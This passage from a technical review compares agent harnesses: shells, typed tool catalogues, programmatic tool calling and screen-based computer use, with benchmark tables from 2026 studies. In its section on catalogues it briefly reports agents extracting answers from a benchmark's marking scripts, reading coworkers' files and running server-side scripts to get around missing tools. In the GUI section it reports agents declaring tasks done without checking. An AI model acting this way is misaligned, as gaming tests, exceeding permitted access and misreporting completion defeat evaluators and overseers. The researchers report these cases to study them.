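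A third exception involves two capable Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that they scored 7.37 and 6.21 points higher in a fuller harness, NanoHarness, than in mini-SWE-agent. In tests that varied NanoHarness's components, a large part of the benefit seemed to come from subagents, extra model instances that each take on part of the job. Subagents with task-specific roles improved the score, but general-purpose ones didn't. A richer harness can evidently still help a good model, though the help here came from dividing the work, not from the kind of viewing and editing commands that SWE-agent introduced.

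### What changed in the models

Strong models can do without those commands for four plausible reasons: more training on shell use, longer context, better recovery from errors and the ability to do many things in one command. These reasons are hard to separate because so much changed at once. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) recounts that Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, said of the jump in agents' ability around Christmas 2025 that harnesses, later-stage training and the underlying models had all changed.

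**Training on shell use.** McAteer argues that models gradually learn to do what the harness used to do for them, and engineers then delete that part of the harness. This would explain why a model can lose a tool without losing ability. It also fits GPT-6.1 Terra, if its training relied heavily on tools other than bash. But the evidence is circumstantial. Vals AI observes that models with high scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be good at bash, but this is expected when bash is the only tool they have. A proper test would be to train one of two copies of a model on shell work, then run both copies with and without the extra commands.

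Models with longer context have less need for a 100-line window or a trimmed history. In the 2024 ablation, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse with its full history, though the difference could have been due to chance. *Beyond the Model* found that its newer models did worse when the harness compressed their history. But longer context can't be the whole explanation, because the strongest models often don't need much of it. In the BOBA experiment, Opus 5.5 made a median of 216 model calls per chain, or about 11 per request, while GPT-4 Turbo's budget allowed 30 to 40 turns for a single bug.

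SWE-agent's syntax check helped a model that often got stuck on a broken edit, and weaker models still get stuck. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of security agents, 37% of runs ended in loops in which the agent repeated a command 23 times on average. An automated optimiser then designed a harness for Google's Gemma-4-31B that interrupts the agent after three repeats and has an edit tool that rejects ambiguous matches. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a small model matched a frontier model on a budget-approval task, at 8% of the cost, once the harness took over much of the planning and the recovery from tool mistakes.

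Strong models recover better, but only from errors they know about. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the models repaired 8 to 30% of newly failing tests when nobody told them of the failure, and 28 to 60% after one message about it. A shell reports many errors by itself, such as a program that crashes, so a strong model may not need a special syntax check. The most useful missing figure is how often a current model recovers from a broken edit in plain bash, which could be compared with the 57.2% that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo after one rejected edit.

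A model that writes good short programs can build tools as it needs them and chain several steps into one command. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026), an essay by a developer who regularly rebuilds his own harness, gives the example of renaming a variable in four files. The agent writes one script that lists each piece of old text, the number of times it should occur and its replacement. If any count is wrong, the script stops before it changes anything. Otherwise it makes all the changes, and the same command then checks the syntax, runs the tests and prints a summary.

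SWE-agent would need up to six separate edits to do this, plus steps to find each place to edit. A linter also can't reject the script's changes halfway through, because the script makes them all before the check runs. The same method can keep irrelevant text out of the history. In another of the essay's examples, the agent loads large compressed logs into a temporary database and prints only the five web addresses with the most failures.

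Chaining fits the 2024 ablations well, because the largest losses came from changes that spread a simple job over more turns. A later model can save those turns by chaining commands in bash. The direct evidence is still thin. The developer compared a shell-centred harness with one with separate file tools and found the shell "on par or better", but he gives no scores.

He had argued for separate tools a few months earlier, because a careless shell command could fill the context with output or damage a file. He changed his mind partly because models had improved and partly because the harness can provide the same protection without extra tools. It can shorten long output, report whether a command succeeded and block dangerous actions. He kept one tool besides the shell, a viewer for images and other media. A shell command can save a screenshot to a file, but the model can't see the picture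 unless the harness passes it on as an image.

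## Typed tools, programs over tools, and the shell in office work

In *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, agents did better at office work with only a shell than with typed tools. Most comparisons of harnesses use programming tasks, and programmers already do much of their work in a shell. Office work is spread across chat programs, shared folders, issue trackers and spreadsheets, so tools made for each service might be expected to help more there. The study tested two models on 654 tasks, and the shell alone beat typed tools by 21.8 to 24.5 points on one benchmark and by 4.8 to 7.4 on the other. The larger gap is hard to interpret because the researchers wrote that benchmark's typed tools themselves, and an agent can't do what its tools leave out.

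### Five interfaces

In one of the tasks, the agent has to compare résumés stored in ownCloud, a file-sharing service, with hiring requirements in the chat program Rocket.Chat. The five interfaces offer different ways to do it:

- **Typed tools.** The agent calls functions from a fixed catalogue, such as `rocketchat_get_channel_history` for the requirements and `owncloud_read_pdf` for a résumé. Every result goes into the message list.
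- **Shell.** The agent has only bash and must work out how to reach each service, for example with `curl`, a program that sends web requests. It can download all the résumés in a loop and print only the relevant lines.
- **Typed tools and shell.** The agent has both and chooses between them.
- **Shell with saved tools.** The agent has a shell and a folder that persists from one task to the next. Its prompt encourages it to save useful programs there and use them again.
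- **Programmatic tool calling.** The agent writes a short Python program that may call only the functions in the catalogue. The program can loop over the résumés and return just the names of suitable candidates, but it can't run other commands.

The idea of acting through code goes back to *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), in which models that wrote Python instead of filling in a fixed format had success rates up to 20 points higher and took up to 30% fewer actions. Programmatic tool calling restricts this approach by letting the developer's application decide which tools a program may call, as OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* explains. It reduces token use mainly because a program can filter data before it reaches the model's context, according to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*. The reduction can be large, since Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool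 use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that tool definitions and results sometimes take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads a request.

### Scores and costs

The first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software firm with four online services and 17 coworkers. GPT-5 plays the coworkers, and the agent can message them. The 174 tasks range from programming to personnel and administration. Automatic checks award credit for each stage completed, and tasks that need more effort count more toward the score. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. A language model grades the answer and any changed files against a list of criteria.

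Mak and colleagues kept the model, task text, basic prompt and stopping rules the same across interfaces. Only the saved-tools and programmatic versions had extra instructions. These are the results for TheAgentCompany, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets and average tokens and cost per task:

| Interface | Opus 4.8 score | Tokens | Cost | GPT-5.5 score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
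| Typed tools | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 945k | $1.20 | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 465k | $0.66 |
| Typed tools and shell | 67.2% (61.3–73.0) | 569k | $0.55 | 66.3% (60.3–72.2) | 508k | $0.60 |
| Shell | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) | 264k | $0.37 | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) | 377k | $0.56 |
| Shell with saved tools | 67.1% (61.2–72.7) | 249k | $0.35 | 66.4% (61.0–71.8) | 436k | $0.61 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (46.8–59.1) | 406k | $0.64 | 45.1% (39.2–51.2) | 242k | $0.54 |

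On APEX-Agents, the order is similar but the gaps are smaller:

| Interface | Opus 4.8 score | Tokens | Cost | GPT-5.5 score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 41.1% (37.4–44.8) | 397k | $0.73 | 39.8% (36.1–43.4) | 328k | $0.52 |
| Typed tools and shell | 47.2% (43.5–50.8) | 396k | $0.60 | 45.5% (41.8–49.3) | 257k | $0.42 |
| Shell | 48.5% (44.9–52.2) | 215k | $0.48 | 44.6% (40.8–48.3) | 176k | $0.40 |
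| Shell with saved tools | 46.9% (43.3–50.7) | 237k | $0.50 | 45.9% (42.2–49.7) | 228k | $0.44 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 40.1% (36.5–43.7) | 337k | $0.61 | 37.8% (34.2–41.5) | 256k | $0.48 |

With a threshold at a score of 50% on TheAgentCompany, both models would pass with the shell and fail with typed tools.

Mak and colleagues also compared the interfaces task by task. Averaged over both models, the shell scored higher than typed tools by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany (20.6 to 29.0) and by 6.2 on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). The TheAgentCompany gap is slightly larger than the one calculated from the table because this analysis weights every task equally.

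Adding typed tools to the shell changed the score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (−3.0 to 1.9) and −0.2 on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to 1.9). These intervals make an average gain of more than about two points unlikely. Programs that the agents saved as tools brought no detectable gain either. On TheAgentCompany, 10 of the 15 most-used saved programs did roughly what tools in the typed catalogue already did. Agents used the most popular one, a script for reaching ownCloud, in 122 runs.

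Programmatic tool calling scored 3.5 points higher than ordinary typed calls on TheAgentCompany (0.8 to 6.2), and nearly all of the gain came from Opus 4.8. The two scored about the same on APEX-Agents. Programmatic calling used 15 to 57% fewer tokens than typed calls but scored well below the shell on both benchmarks.

### What the agents did differently

The shell saved tokens by letting an agent combine several operations in one call, for example by passing one command's output to another or by looping over files. Nearly all shell calls in the logs from TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents did this. A typical call on TheAgentCompany contained four commands, while on APEX-Agents it was more often a single program of about 12 lines.

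The typical number of calls fell from 13.0 to 7.5 on APEX-Agents, but only from 14.0 to 12.8 on TheAgentCompany. The main difference on TheAgentCompany was the amount of text per call. Calls and their results took up 19.6k tokens in a typical task with typed tools and 9.0k with the shell. Keeping text out of the message list saves tokens at every later step.

The tool descriptions also increase token use, since every request has to include them. When Opus 4.8 had the 60-tool catalogue as well as the shell, it used more than twice as many tokens as with the shell alone.

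On TheAgentCompany, 16.2% of calls with typed tools exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% of calls with the shell. The shell agents may not have repeated less work, however, because a shell loop can repeat an operation many times within a single logged call. Some repeated calls are also sensible, such as checking a chat again for a coworker's reply.

Individual calls were about equally reliable, with 93.3% succeeding for typed tools and 92.1% for the shell. Programmatic tool calling was much less reliable, with 65.2% of calls succeeding on TheAgentCompany and 86.2% on APEX-Agents. A program usually contained about two typed calls. If each had a 93.3% chance of success and one failure made the whole program fail, about 87% of programs should have worked on TheAgentCompany. The same calculation for APEX-Agents gives 83%, close to the actual figure. Something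 other than failed typed calls must therefore have broken many of the programs on TheAgentCompany. Mak and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble coordinating several calls and handling failures partway through a program.

Models generally seem able to call tools by writing programs. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared programs with ordinary typed calls on 309 short function-calling problems. Eleven of 14 models did at least as well with programs, and Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% both ways. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored about 20 to 27 points lower with programs. They often wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a line break, so the program wouldn't run.

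However, the functions in this test only recorded the model's requests, without contacting a real service. A model could get full marks without handling a missing file or an unexpected reply, as it must in TheAgentCompany. Together, the two studies suggest that Opus 4.8 can write a correct program over tools but has more trouble when it can't predict what the tools will return.

### What the catalogue left out

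Like the shell, programmatic tool calling lets the model chain operations, loop over files and keep intermediate results out of its context. On TheAgentCompany, it closed only 3.5 points of the shell's 24.6-point lead, which suggests that these features don't account for most of that lead. The broken programs may have hidden some of the benefit, but a simpler explanation is that the programs depended on the same catalogue as the ordinary typed calls.

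TheAgentCompany has no typed tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, of which 54 work with the online services and six with local files. They meant the tools to cover what the tasks required, but the tools didn't cover everything a shell could reach. The six file tools can list, read and write files, including spreadsheets and slides, but none can run a program, so an agent couldn't test its fixes locally.

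Several results fit this explanation. The gap between the shell and typed tools was widest in software engineering. Agents with typed tools failed mainly because they left work incomplete or couldn't get access to something. Across 348 task-model pairs, agents scored higher with the shell in 161 and with typed tools in 15. Still, badly designed tools could produce a similar pattern even if every necessary action were available.

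The 20 typed tools in APEX-Agents came with the benchmark, and the results there were more mixed. The shell scored higher in 220 pairings, typed tools scored higher in 144, and the other 596 were ties. Agents failed for similar reasons through all five interfaces, such as omitting a requirement or misapplying a professional rule. The interface mattered least in corporate law, where a shell can't make up for a poor understanding of contracts. The smaller gap between the shell and typed tools could therefore be due as much to the type of work as to a better tool catalogue.

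*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating what an interface lets an agent do from how easy it makes the work. The researchers, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. They used existing tool catalogues based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to publish typed tools. The ServiceNow catalogue had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks required something that none of them offered, such as ordering an item.

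Excluding the impossible tasks on all three platforms left 444. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.6% with the catalogues and 72.7% with a shell, a gap of 21 points, compared with 40 on the full set. The remaining gap reflects limits in what the typed tools can do as well as how easy they are to use. For example, a typed tool for reporting an incident might accept only a few of the dozens of details that the platform accepts, leaving an agent unable to enter the others.

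The researchers then built an agent with no shell, no file access and a single typed tool, `api_call`. The model fills in four fields to send any request it likes to the platform's programming interface, and the harness handles the login. Sonnet 4.6 scored as follows:

| Platform | Tools in the catalogue | Catalogue | One general tool | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (IT support) | 83 | 11.5% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
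| GitLab (software projects) | 81 | 45.2% | 80.8% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext (business records) | 7 | 55.6% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| All 729 tasks | | 32.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

The general tool, `api_call`, matched the shell and cost $0.15 per task instead of $0.56. The catalogues scored low because each tool allowed so little, not because the tools were typed, since `api_call` is typed too. The catalogue with seven tools came closest to the shell because its tools worked on many types of record.

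On ServiceNow, Sonnet 4.6 used the shell mostly to send web requests, and 97.3% of its calls in the shell version ran `curl`. Bechard and colleagues point out that their tasks usually needed only a few requests. To update 50 records, an agent with the general tool would need a separate call for each one, whereas a shell agent could write one loop. Chaining may therefore matter more in longer jobs than in this test.

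The gap of 22 to 25 points on TheAgentCompany is thus best read as the points lost by using that particular tool catalogue. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain with broader tools. A sixth version of the experiment, with one general tool for each service and another for running programs, would help settle this.

### The same actions in two notations

Another way to separate reach from ease is to make the available actions identical. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, did this for MCP-style typed calls and a command line by generating both interfaces from one list of permitted actions. To go to the greenhouse, for example, a model with typed calls names the tool `scienceworld__go_to` and sets `destination` to `greenhouse`. A model with the command line writes `bench scienceworld go-to --destination 'greenhouse'`. The software translates both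 into the same internal action, then checks and executes it the same way. The interfaces differ only in how they describe the actions, how the model must write them and how the feedback looks.

Shi and colleagues tested six models with a command line and with typed calls on 334 tasks in text-based simulations of household chores, online shopping and school science. Neither interface was better overall. The command line scored higher in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and simulation, and typed calls in eight. Each combination had only 100 to 134 tasks, so many of the gaps could be chance. The largest gap is too big to be chance. It was on household chores, where Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with the command line and 20.1% with typed calls. On shopping, the same model scored 4.9 points higher with typed calls.

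The notation probably also affected what the agents did. In 94.3% of the 2,004 pairs of runs, the two agents diverged, usually early and usually because they chose different actions. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes the interface a likely cause, but it would help to know how often two runs through the same interface diverge.

One shopping run shows how a small difference in notation can lead to failure. The agent searched for "men's dress shirts" with the phrase in single quotation marks. The command line treated the apostrophe in "men's" as the closing quotation mark and rejected the command. The agent tried again without the apostrophe, took a different path and ran out of steps. With typed calls, the same model avoided the quoting error and bought the right shirt.

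Shi and colleagues also tested a harness that steps in after certain failures. It has the model state its intended action in a neutral form and then correct only the notation. They tried it only with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.8 to 9.0 points higher. This supports the view that some failures came from errors in writing an action rather than in choosing it.

However, unlike bash, the command line in this study accepts only one listed command at a time and has no loops, chaining or way to run a program. The comparison isolates the effect of notation, but it leaves out the features that saved the most tokens in office work. Four of the six models also had only 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to models such as Opus 4.8.

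*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a real shell. It tested three models on fixing software bugs with each of six sets of tools, keeping the possible actions as similar as possible. One set was bash alone, another added typed tools for searching, viewing and editing files, and a third had the model act only through Python. Across 11,700 runs, each model solved about the same share of bugs with every set.

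The interface did affect consistency and the number of steps. With typed tools, the chance that the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, solved the same bug in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 were at most about three points. Agents using Python got similar results to those using bash, with 41.6% fewer steps. The study covers only 65 bugs, but it supports the same reading of the office results. Most of the difference in scores disappears when the interfaces let an agent do the same things, and the remaining difference is mainly in efficiency and reliability.

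In everyday harnesses, an agent may not use the interface that a researcher assigns to it. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) attached an MCP catalogue for GitHub in 21 runs, but agents used it exclusively in only six. In others, they worked partly or entirely through the shell, and explicitly telling them to use the assigned interface made little difference. The main experiment blocked the shell's access to GitHub in the MCP runs, and agents completed the task in 16 of 19 runs with each interface. Costs varied too widely to show which interface was cheaper.

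### The case for a catalogue

Even if a shell does as well as typed tools or better, an organisation might still choose a catalogue of typed tools so that it can decide in advance which actions the agent can take. A customer-service agent that can only look up orders and draft replies has no tool for deleting an account. Typed calls are also easier to check and record than arbitrary shell commands. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where an organisation can isolate the agent, and programmatic tool calling where security or legal rules require a fixed set of tools. In their trial runs, some agents misused the shell by finding the benchmark's marking scripts online and extracting the answers, or by reading the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the runs they reported.

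A catalogue provides this control only if none of its tools is too powerful. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues found that agents without a suitable tool used another one to create a script on the platform's server, then ran it to get the data, which was harder to audit than an ordinary request. The researchers would instead limit the agent's account, for example to read-only access, and restrict which addresses the agent can contact. Those limits apply whether the agent uses typed tools or a shell, but the study didn't test them against an agent trying to get around them.

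If an organisation enforces a narrow catalogue of tools, a low score with those tools may accurately measure what the deployed agent can do, and possibly justify a different threshold. The score is much weaker evidence of what the same model could do with a shell.

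## Screens and clicks compared with commands and programming interfaces

Shells and typed tools work only on software that accepts commands. Many programs and websites offer only a screen, so an agent must use them as a person does, by looking and clicking. Agents used to be much worse at this than at writing commands. In a 2025 test of programming work, the best agent solved 22.9% of tasks through the screen alone, and 50.7% once it could also edit files directly and run shell commands. In a comparison from November 2026, newer models' scores with the two kinds of interface were within four points of each other. Commands still have a large advantage in long or repetitive jobs, but some tasks need a screen no matter how well the model writes commands.

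### From screenshot to click

OSWorld, a common test of desktop agents, gives the agent a real operating system, usually Ubuntu Linux, inside a virtual machine. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task starts from a saved copy of the machine with certain files and programs open. At each step, the model finds what it needs in a screenshot, such as a Save button, and chooses a click or keystroke. The harness then returns a new screenshot. When the run ends, a script inspects the machine to see whether the task is done.

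Visual grounding is the ability to find the right place on the screen. Early models were poor at giving exact pixel coordinates, so harnesses often drew numbered labels over the buttons and text fields and let the model pick a number. Models trained for computer use now output the coordinates themselves.

Misplaced clicks were the most obvious weakness of the older models. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Programming with Pixels*, describe an agent that was supposed to enter 50 in a field on a code editor's settings page but typed it into the search bar. Another agent reported text in a field that wasn't on the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.0, the best screen agent they tested, made at least one visual error in 95% of its runs.

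Graphical interfaces also require more steps. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. Agents using commands created the pages, shapes and connecting lines directly, while agents using a mouse had to place and label each shape individually and ran out of steps before finishing the diagram. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 which menus to use and the order of actions for 176 tasks, it worked about 20% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task.

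The agent also can't see everything that matters. A document may look finished on the screen but be unsaved, and Zhou and colleagues saw agents declare success without checking that the file existed. Information from an earlier window can disappear too, because screenshots take up a lot of context and harnesses discard old ones. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, a 2026 study of phone tasks, found that no screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps, and attributed this to the difficulty of keeping track of the apps while seeing one screenshot at a time.

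Agents that use a screen can work in more applications than agents limited to a command line. *OpenComputer* (2026) had to remove applications whose tasks made no sense from a terminal before comparing screen agents with a command-line agent. A mouse and keyboard work in those applications, and also on websites that publish no programming interface (API), the set of requests that other software can send to a service.

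### Programming through an editor window

*Programming with Pixels* put agents in front of VSCode, a popular code editor. Its 300 test tasks cover 15 kinds of work, from fixing bugs to copying a web page from a picture. In one version, the agent had only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, with numbered labels to help it. In another, it could also edit files and run bash through text commands, and it received a screenshot only when it asked for one. The comparison also included mini-SWE-agent. These are the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.0:

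| Type of work | Screen only | Screen, file editing and bash | Mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing code | 14.3% | 53.5% | 49.4% |
| Code based on images | 37.3% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| Specialised programming | 6.7% | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| Editor settings and general tasks | 40.0% | 38.3% | 37.5% |

The screen agent could read and understand code but had trouble editing it. On simple exercises that involve completing a single function, it scored 25%, while the agent that could edit files directly scored 100%. It did no worse than the others at tasks such as changing the editor's settings. Mini-SWE-agent scored 48.8% overall and the agent with both interfaces scored 50.7%, so the screen added little once the agent had a shell.

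Aggarwal and Welleck stopped every run after 20 steps, which probably widened the gap, since one shell command can replace many clicks. But the gap fell from 35.0 points with Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in October 2024, to 27.8 points with Sonnet 4.0, released in May 2025.

### The same desktop tasks through both interfaces

By June 2026, agents using the screen could outperform agents using commands. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet and a web browser. For each task, both kinds had the same goal, starting point and automatic checks. The screen agents could only click, type and scroll, while the command-line agents used CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each application.

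| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | not tested | 69.3% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the best result for each interface, 59.1% against 48.2%, but those results come from different models. The three models they tested with both interfaces scored 24 to 35 points higher when using the screen.

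The instructions allowed the command-line agents to use the shell only to find and run ready-made commands and to inspect files, not to write scripts that changed a document, so these figures don't show that screens are better than shells. The agents' interface was closer to a catalogue of typed tools than to a raw shell, and it had the same weakness as the catalogues in office work. The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the automatic checks looked for. In a sample of 80 failures by GPT-5.5, the researchers traced 93.8% to missing or faulty commands. For example, the agents couldn't reliably add chapter labels to an audio recording, which takes a few clicks in the application itself.

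After GPT-5.5 repaired the commands, its score rose to 69.3%. This is an upper limit, because the repairs drew on the checks used to grade the tasks, and the screen agents got no such help. Even so, GPT-5.5 solved only 35.3% of the web tasks with the repaired commands, whereas GPT-5.4 solved 88.2% through the screen.

Agents worked much faster with commands than through the screen. GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task with the original commands, while GPT-5.4 took seven and a half minutes through the screen. *OpenComputer*, which supplied many of the tasks for this study, found a similar difference on 343 tasks that suited both interfaces. Claude Code took an average of 141 seconds from the command line, compared with 288 seconds for GPT-5.4 and 622 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both working through the screen.

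The phone study got the opposite result on success. Every agent with only bash beat every screen agent on the study's 45 tasks and needed about half as many steps. The largest gap, roughly 52 points, was in tasks that involved collecting and ranking many items. But the researchers chose the tasks to favour commands, and the screen agents used fairly small models. Together, the two studies suggest that which interface does better can depend on which tasks are chosen and how much the commands cover.

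### When an added shell lowers the score

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *MyPCBench* that an agent with both a screen and a shell can score much lower than an agent with only a screen, even though it can do everything the screen-only agent can.

The test simulates the computer of Michael Scott, the office manager from the television series *The Office*. It has 17 web applications, including a bank, a calendar and a food-delivery service, which together hold about 42,000 records of his life. The 184 tasks are requests to a personal assistant, such as sending a colleague $100 or working out how much Michael usually tips. Another model produces the "rubric score" by grading each run against a list of criteria and awarding partial credit.

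GPT-5.5's rubric score fell by roughly 24 points in a preliminary run when the researchers added a shell to its screen tools without further guidance. The agent tended to find an answer in the shell, report it and stop. One task, for instance, is to make a spreadsheet that ranks the people Michael pays each month. An agent can calculate the ranking from the bank's records with a few commands, but it hasn't completed the task until it creates the spreadsheet.

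The remedy was a short hint in the prompt. It told the model to use the shell for looking things up and the screen for carrying out the request. With the hint, the shell raised GPT-5.5's score slightly:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and shell, with hint | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5 | 54.1 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.5 | 48.8 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 39.0 | 42.5 | +3.5 |
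| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.2 | 7.0 | −13.2 |

The three small gains come from single runs and could be due to chance. The loss for Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest model, is too large to be chance. It happened because the model often mixed up the formats of the two tools and produced calls that were valid for neither. The model scored zero on 164 of the 184 tasks.

Some of GPT-5.5's loss may come from the grading. The grader judges each run from its screenshots and list of actions, and many criteria require a visible result in an application, so an agent that completed a job correctly from the shell might get too little credit. But stopping early was a real failure in many runs. Claude models, which got no hint, sometimes did the same. In one long run, an agent read a project-management application's data with `curl` and never opened the three projects that the task required.

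The one-by-one search tool in the 2024 SWE-agent experiment also lowered the agent's score, even though the agent was free to work in other ways. An extra tool changes what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model can also ignore a useful tool. In *Programming with Pixels*, Claude succeeded at 25% of code-reorganisation tasks, but at 75% when the prompt told it to use the editor's own functions for renaming and moving code.

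A tester who gave GPT-5.5 a shell without the hint would have greatly underestimated the model, so Jang and colleagues treat the hint as part of a fair comparison.

### Web tasks from a terminal

Webwright, a harness from Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong, gives the model a terminal instead of a mouse. To use a website, the model writes a program with Playwright, a library that controls a browser. The program can open a page, wait for it to load, fill in a whole form and save a screenshot. The model reads the output, looks at the screenshot if it needs to, and corrects the program. It can close the browser and start again at any time because its work is saved as code.

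*Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, reports that its system completed 86.7% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 84.7% with Claude Opus 4.7 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. On Odysseys, which has 200 longer tasks that span several sites, GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% with Webwright, compared with 33.5% in the benchmark's own ranking. The best earlier result on Odysseys was 44.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

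Replacing clicks with code explains only part of Webwright's 26.6-point gain on Odysseys. Webwright also summarises its history every 20 steps and guards against stopping early, which was a problem on Odysseys too. Before declaring a task done, the agent must run its final program in a clean folder, record logs and screenshots, and pass its own review of the result. The agent in MyPCBench had no such check.

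Webwright also gives the model pictures of the page, but the model acts by writing code instead of choosing where to click. Its results are good evidence that code is a better way to act on websites than single clicks, but they don't show that an agent can do without seeing the page.

An agent can also save programs and reuse them. Lu and colleagues turned finished programs into small command-line tools, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a far weaker model, could then choose the right tool and complete tasks with it. However, a saved program can fail when the website changes.

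Lu and colleagues expect agents to keep using clicks on pages that code can't easily access. The browser-agent company Browser Use does this. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, its co-founder Zunic explains that the company removed its ready-made functions for clicking and typing and let the model write code that controls Chrome directly. On Microsoft's Azure administration site, where much of the content sits in nested frames, that code still clicks at screen coordinates.

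### Tasks that need both

Some programming tasks can't be done from the code alone, because the agent has to see the program run. In one task from *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a game's counter jumps from 0/2 to 2/2 when the player picks up a single item. The agent has to find the fault in the code, fix it and make sure the rest of the game still works.

CUA-SWE has 105 such tasks. Wang and colleagues gave models either code access alone or code access plus screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Agents with code access alone could still run the program, write their own tests and read the output. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score with both interfaces:

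| Area | Tasks | Code only | Code and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 36 | 27.8% | 66.7% |
| Games | 29 | 17.2% | 37.9% |
| Running online services | 20 | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Mobile apps | 20 | 0.0% | 55.0% |

The screen raised Astra's average score across the four areas by 48.6 points, from 11.3% to 59.9%. The gain came mostly from tasks with requirements that weren't in the code. In one mobile task, Astra had to work out 23 connections from a drawing of how a set of gears should turn each other before it could program them. The screen made almost no difference on average when the instructions and code specified everything.

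The screen helps in these tasks mainly by supplying information that the code-only agent can't get. The size of the gain depends on how many such tasks the researchers included, so the 48.6-point figure is weak evidence about programming in general. The results do show that a leading model can score zero on a whole category of work because it lacks a screen.

Agents that have both interfaces often choose the one that suits the task. *HybridCUA* (2026) describes a small model trained to combine them. On OSWorld, the model used commands for 84% of its steps in tasks about files and system settings, and the screen for 74% of its steps in the Chrome browser. To format an essay, it brought the document's window to the front with the mouse, then set the text size and line spacing with a short Python program. It then reopened the saved file from the command line to check the spacing.

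### Current OSWorld scores

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks. When it appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of them and people completed 72.36%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026 using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The top system scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Agents have thus passed the human score on short desktop tasks, although *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that an earlier study found them slower than people.

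OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is much harder than the original OSWorld. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Agents need more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). The best agent at release fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

By late 2026, the partial scores had risen to 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. Fable 5.1 completed only 41.7% of the tasks in full, so whether it passes a 50% threshold depends on the measure. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable. According to Steel.dev, which keeps another ranking, Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Fable's run, and Astra's score comes from a subset of tasks that work offline.

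Not every OSWorld score measures skill with a screen. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists several published results from agents that could run commands as well as click. It also lists scores on OSWorld 2.1, a September revision, separately because both the task files and the harness had changed. Freehand beat Codex on that revision, but it works mainly through bash, so its score could be poor evidence of skill with a mouse.

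### How far the gap has closed

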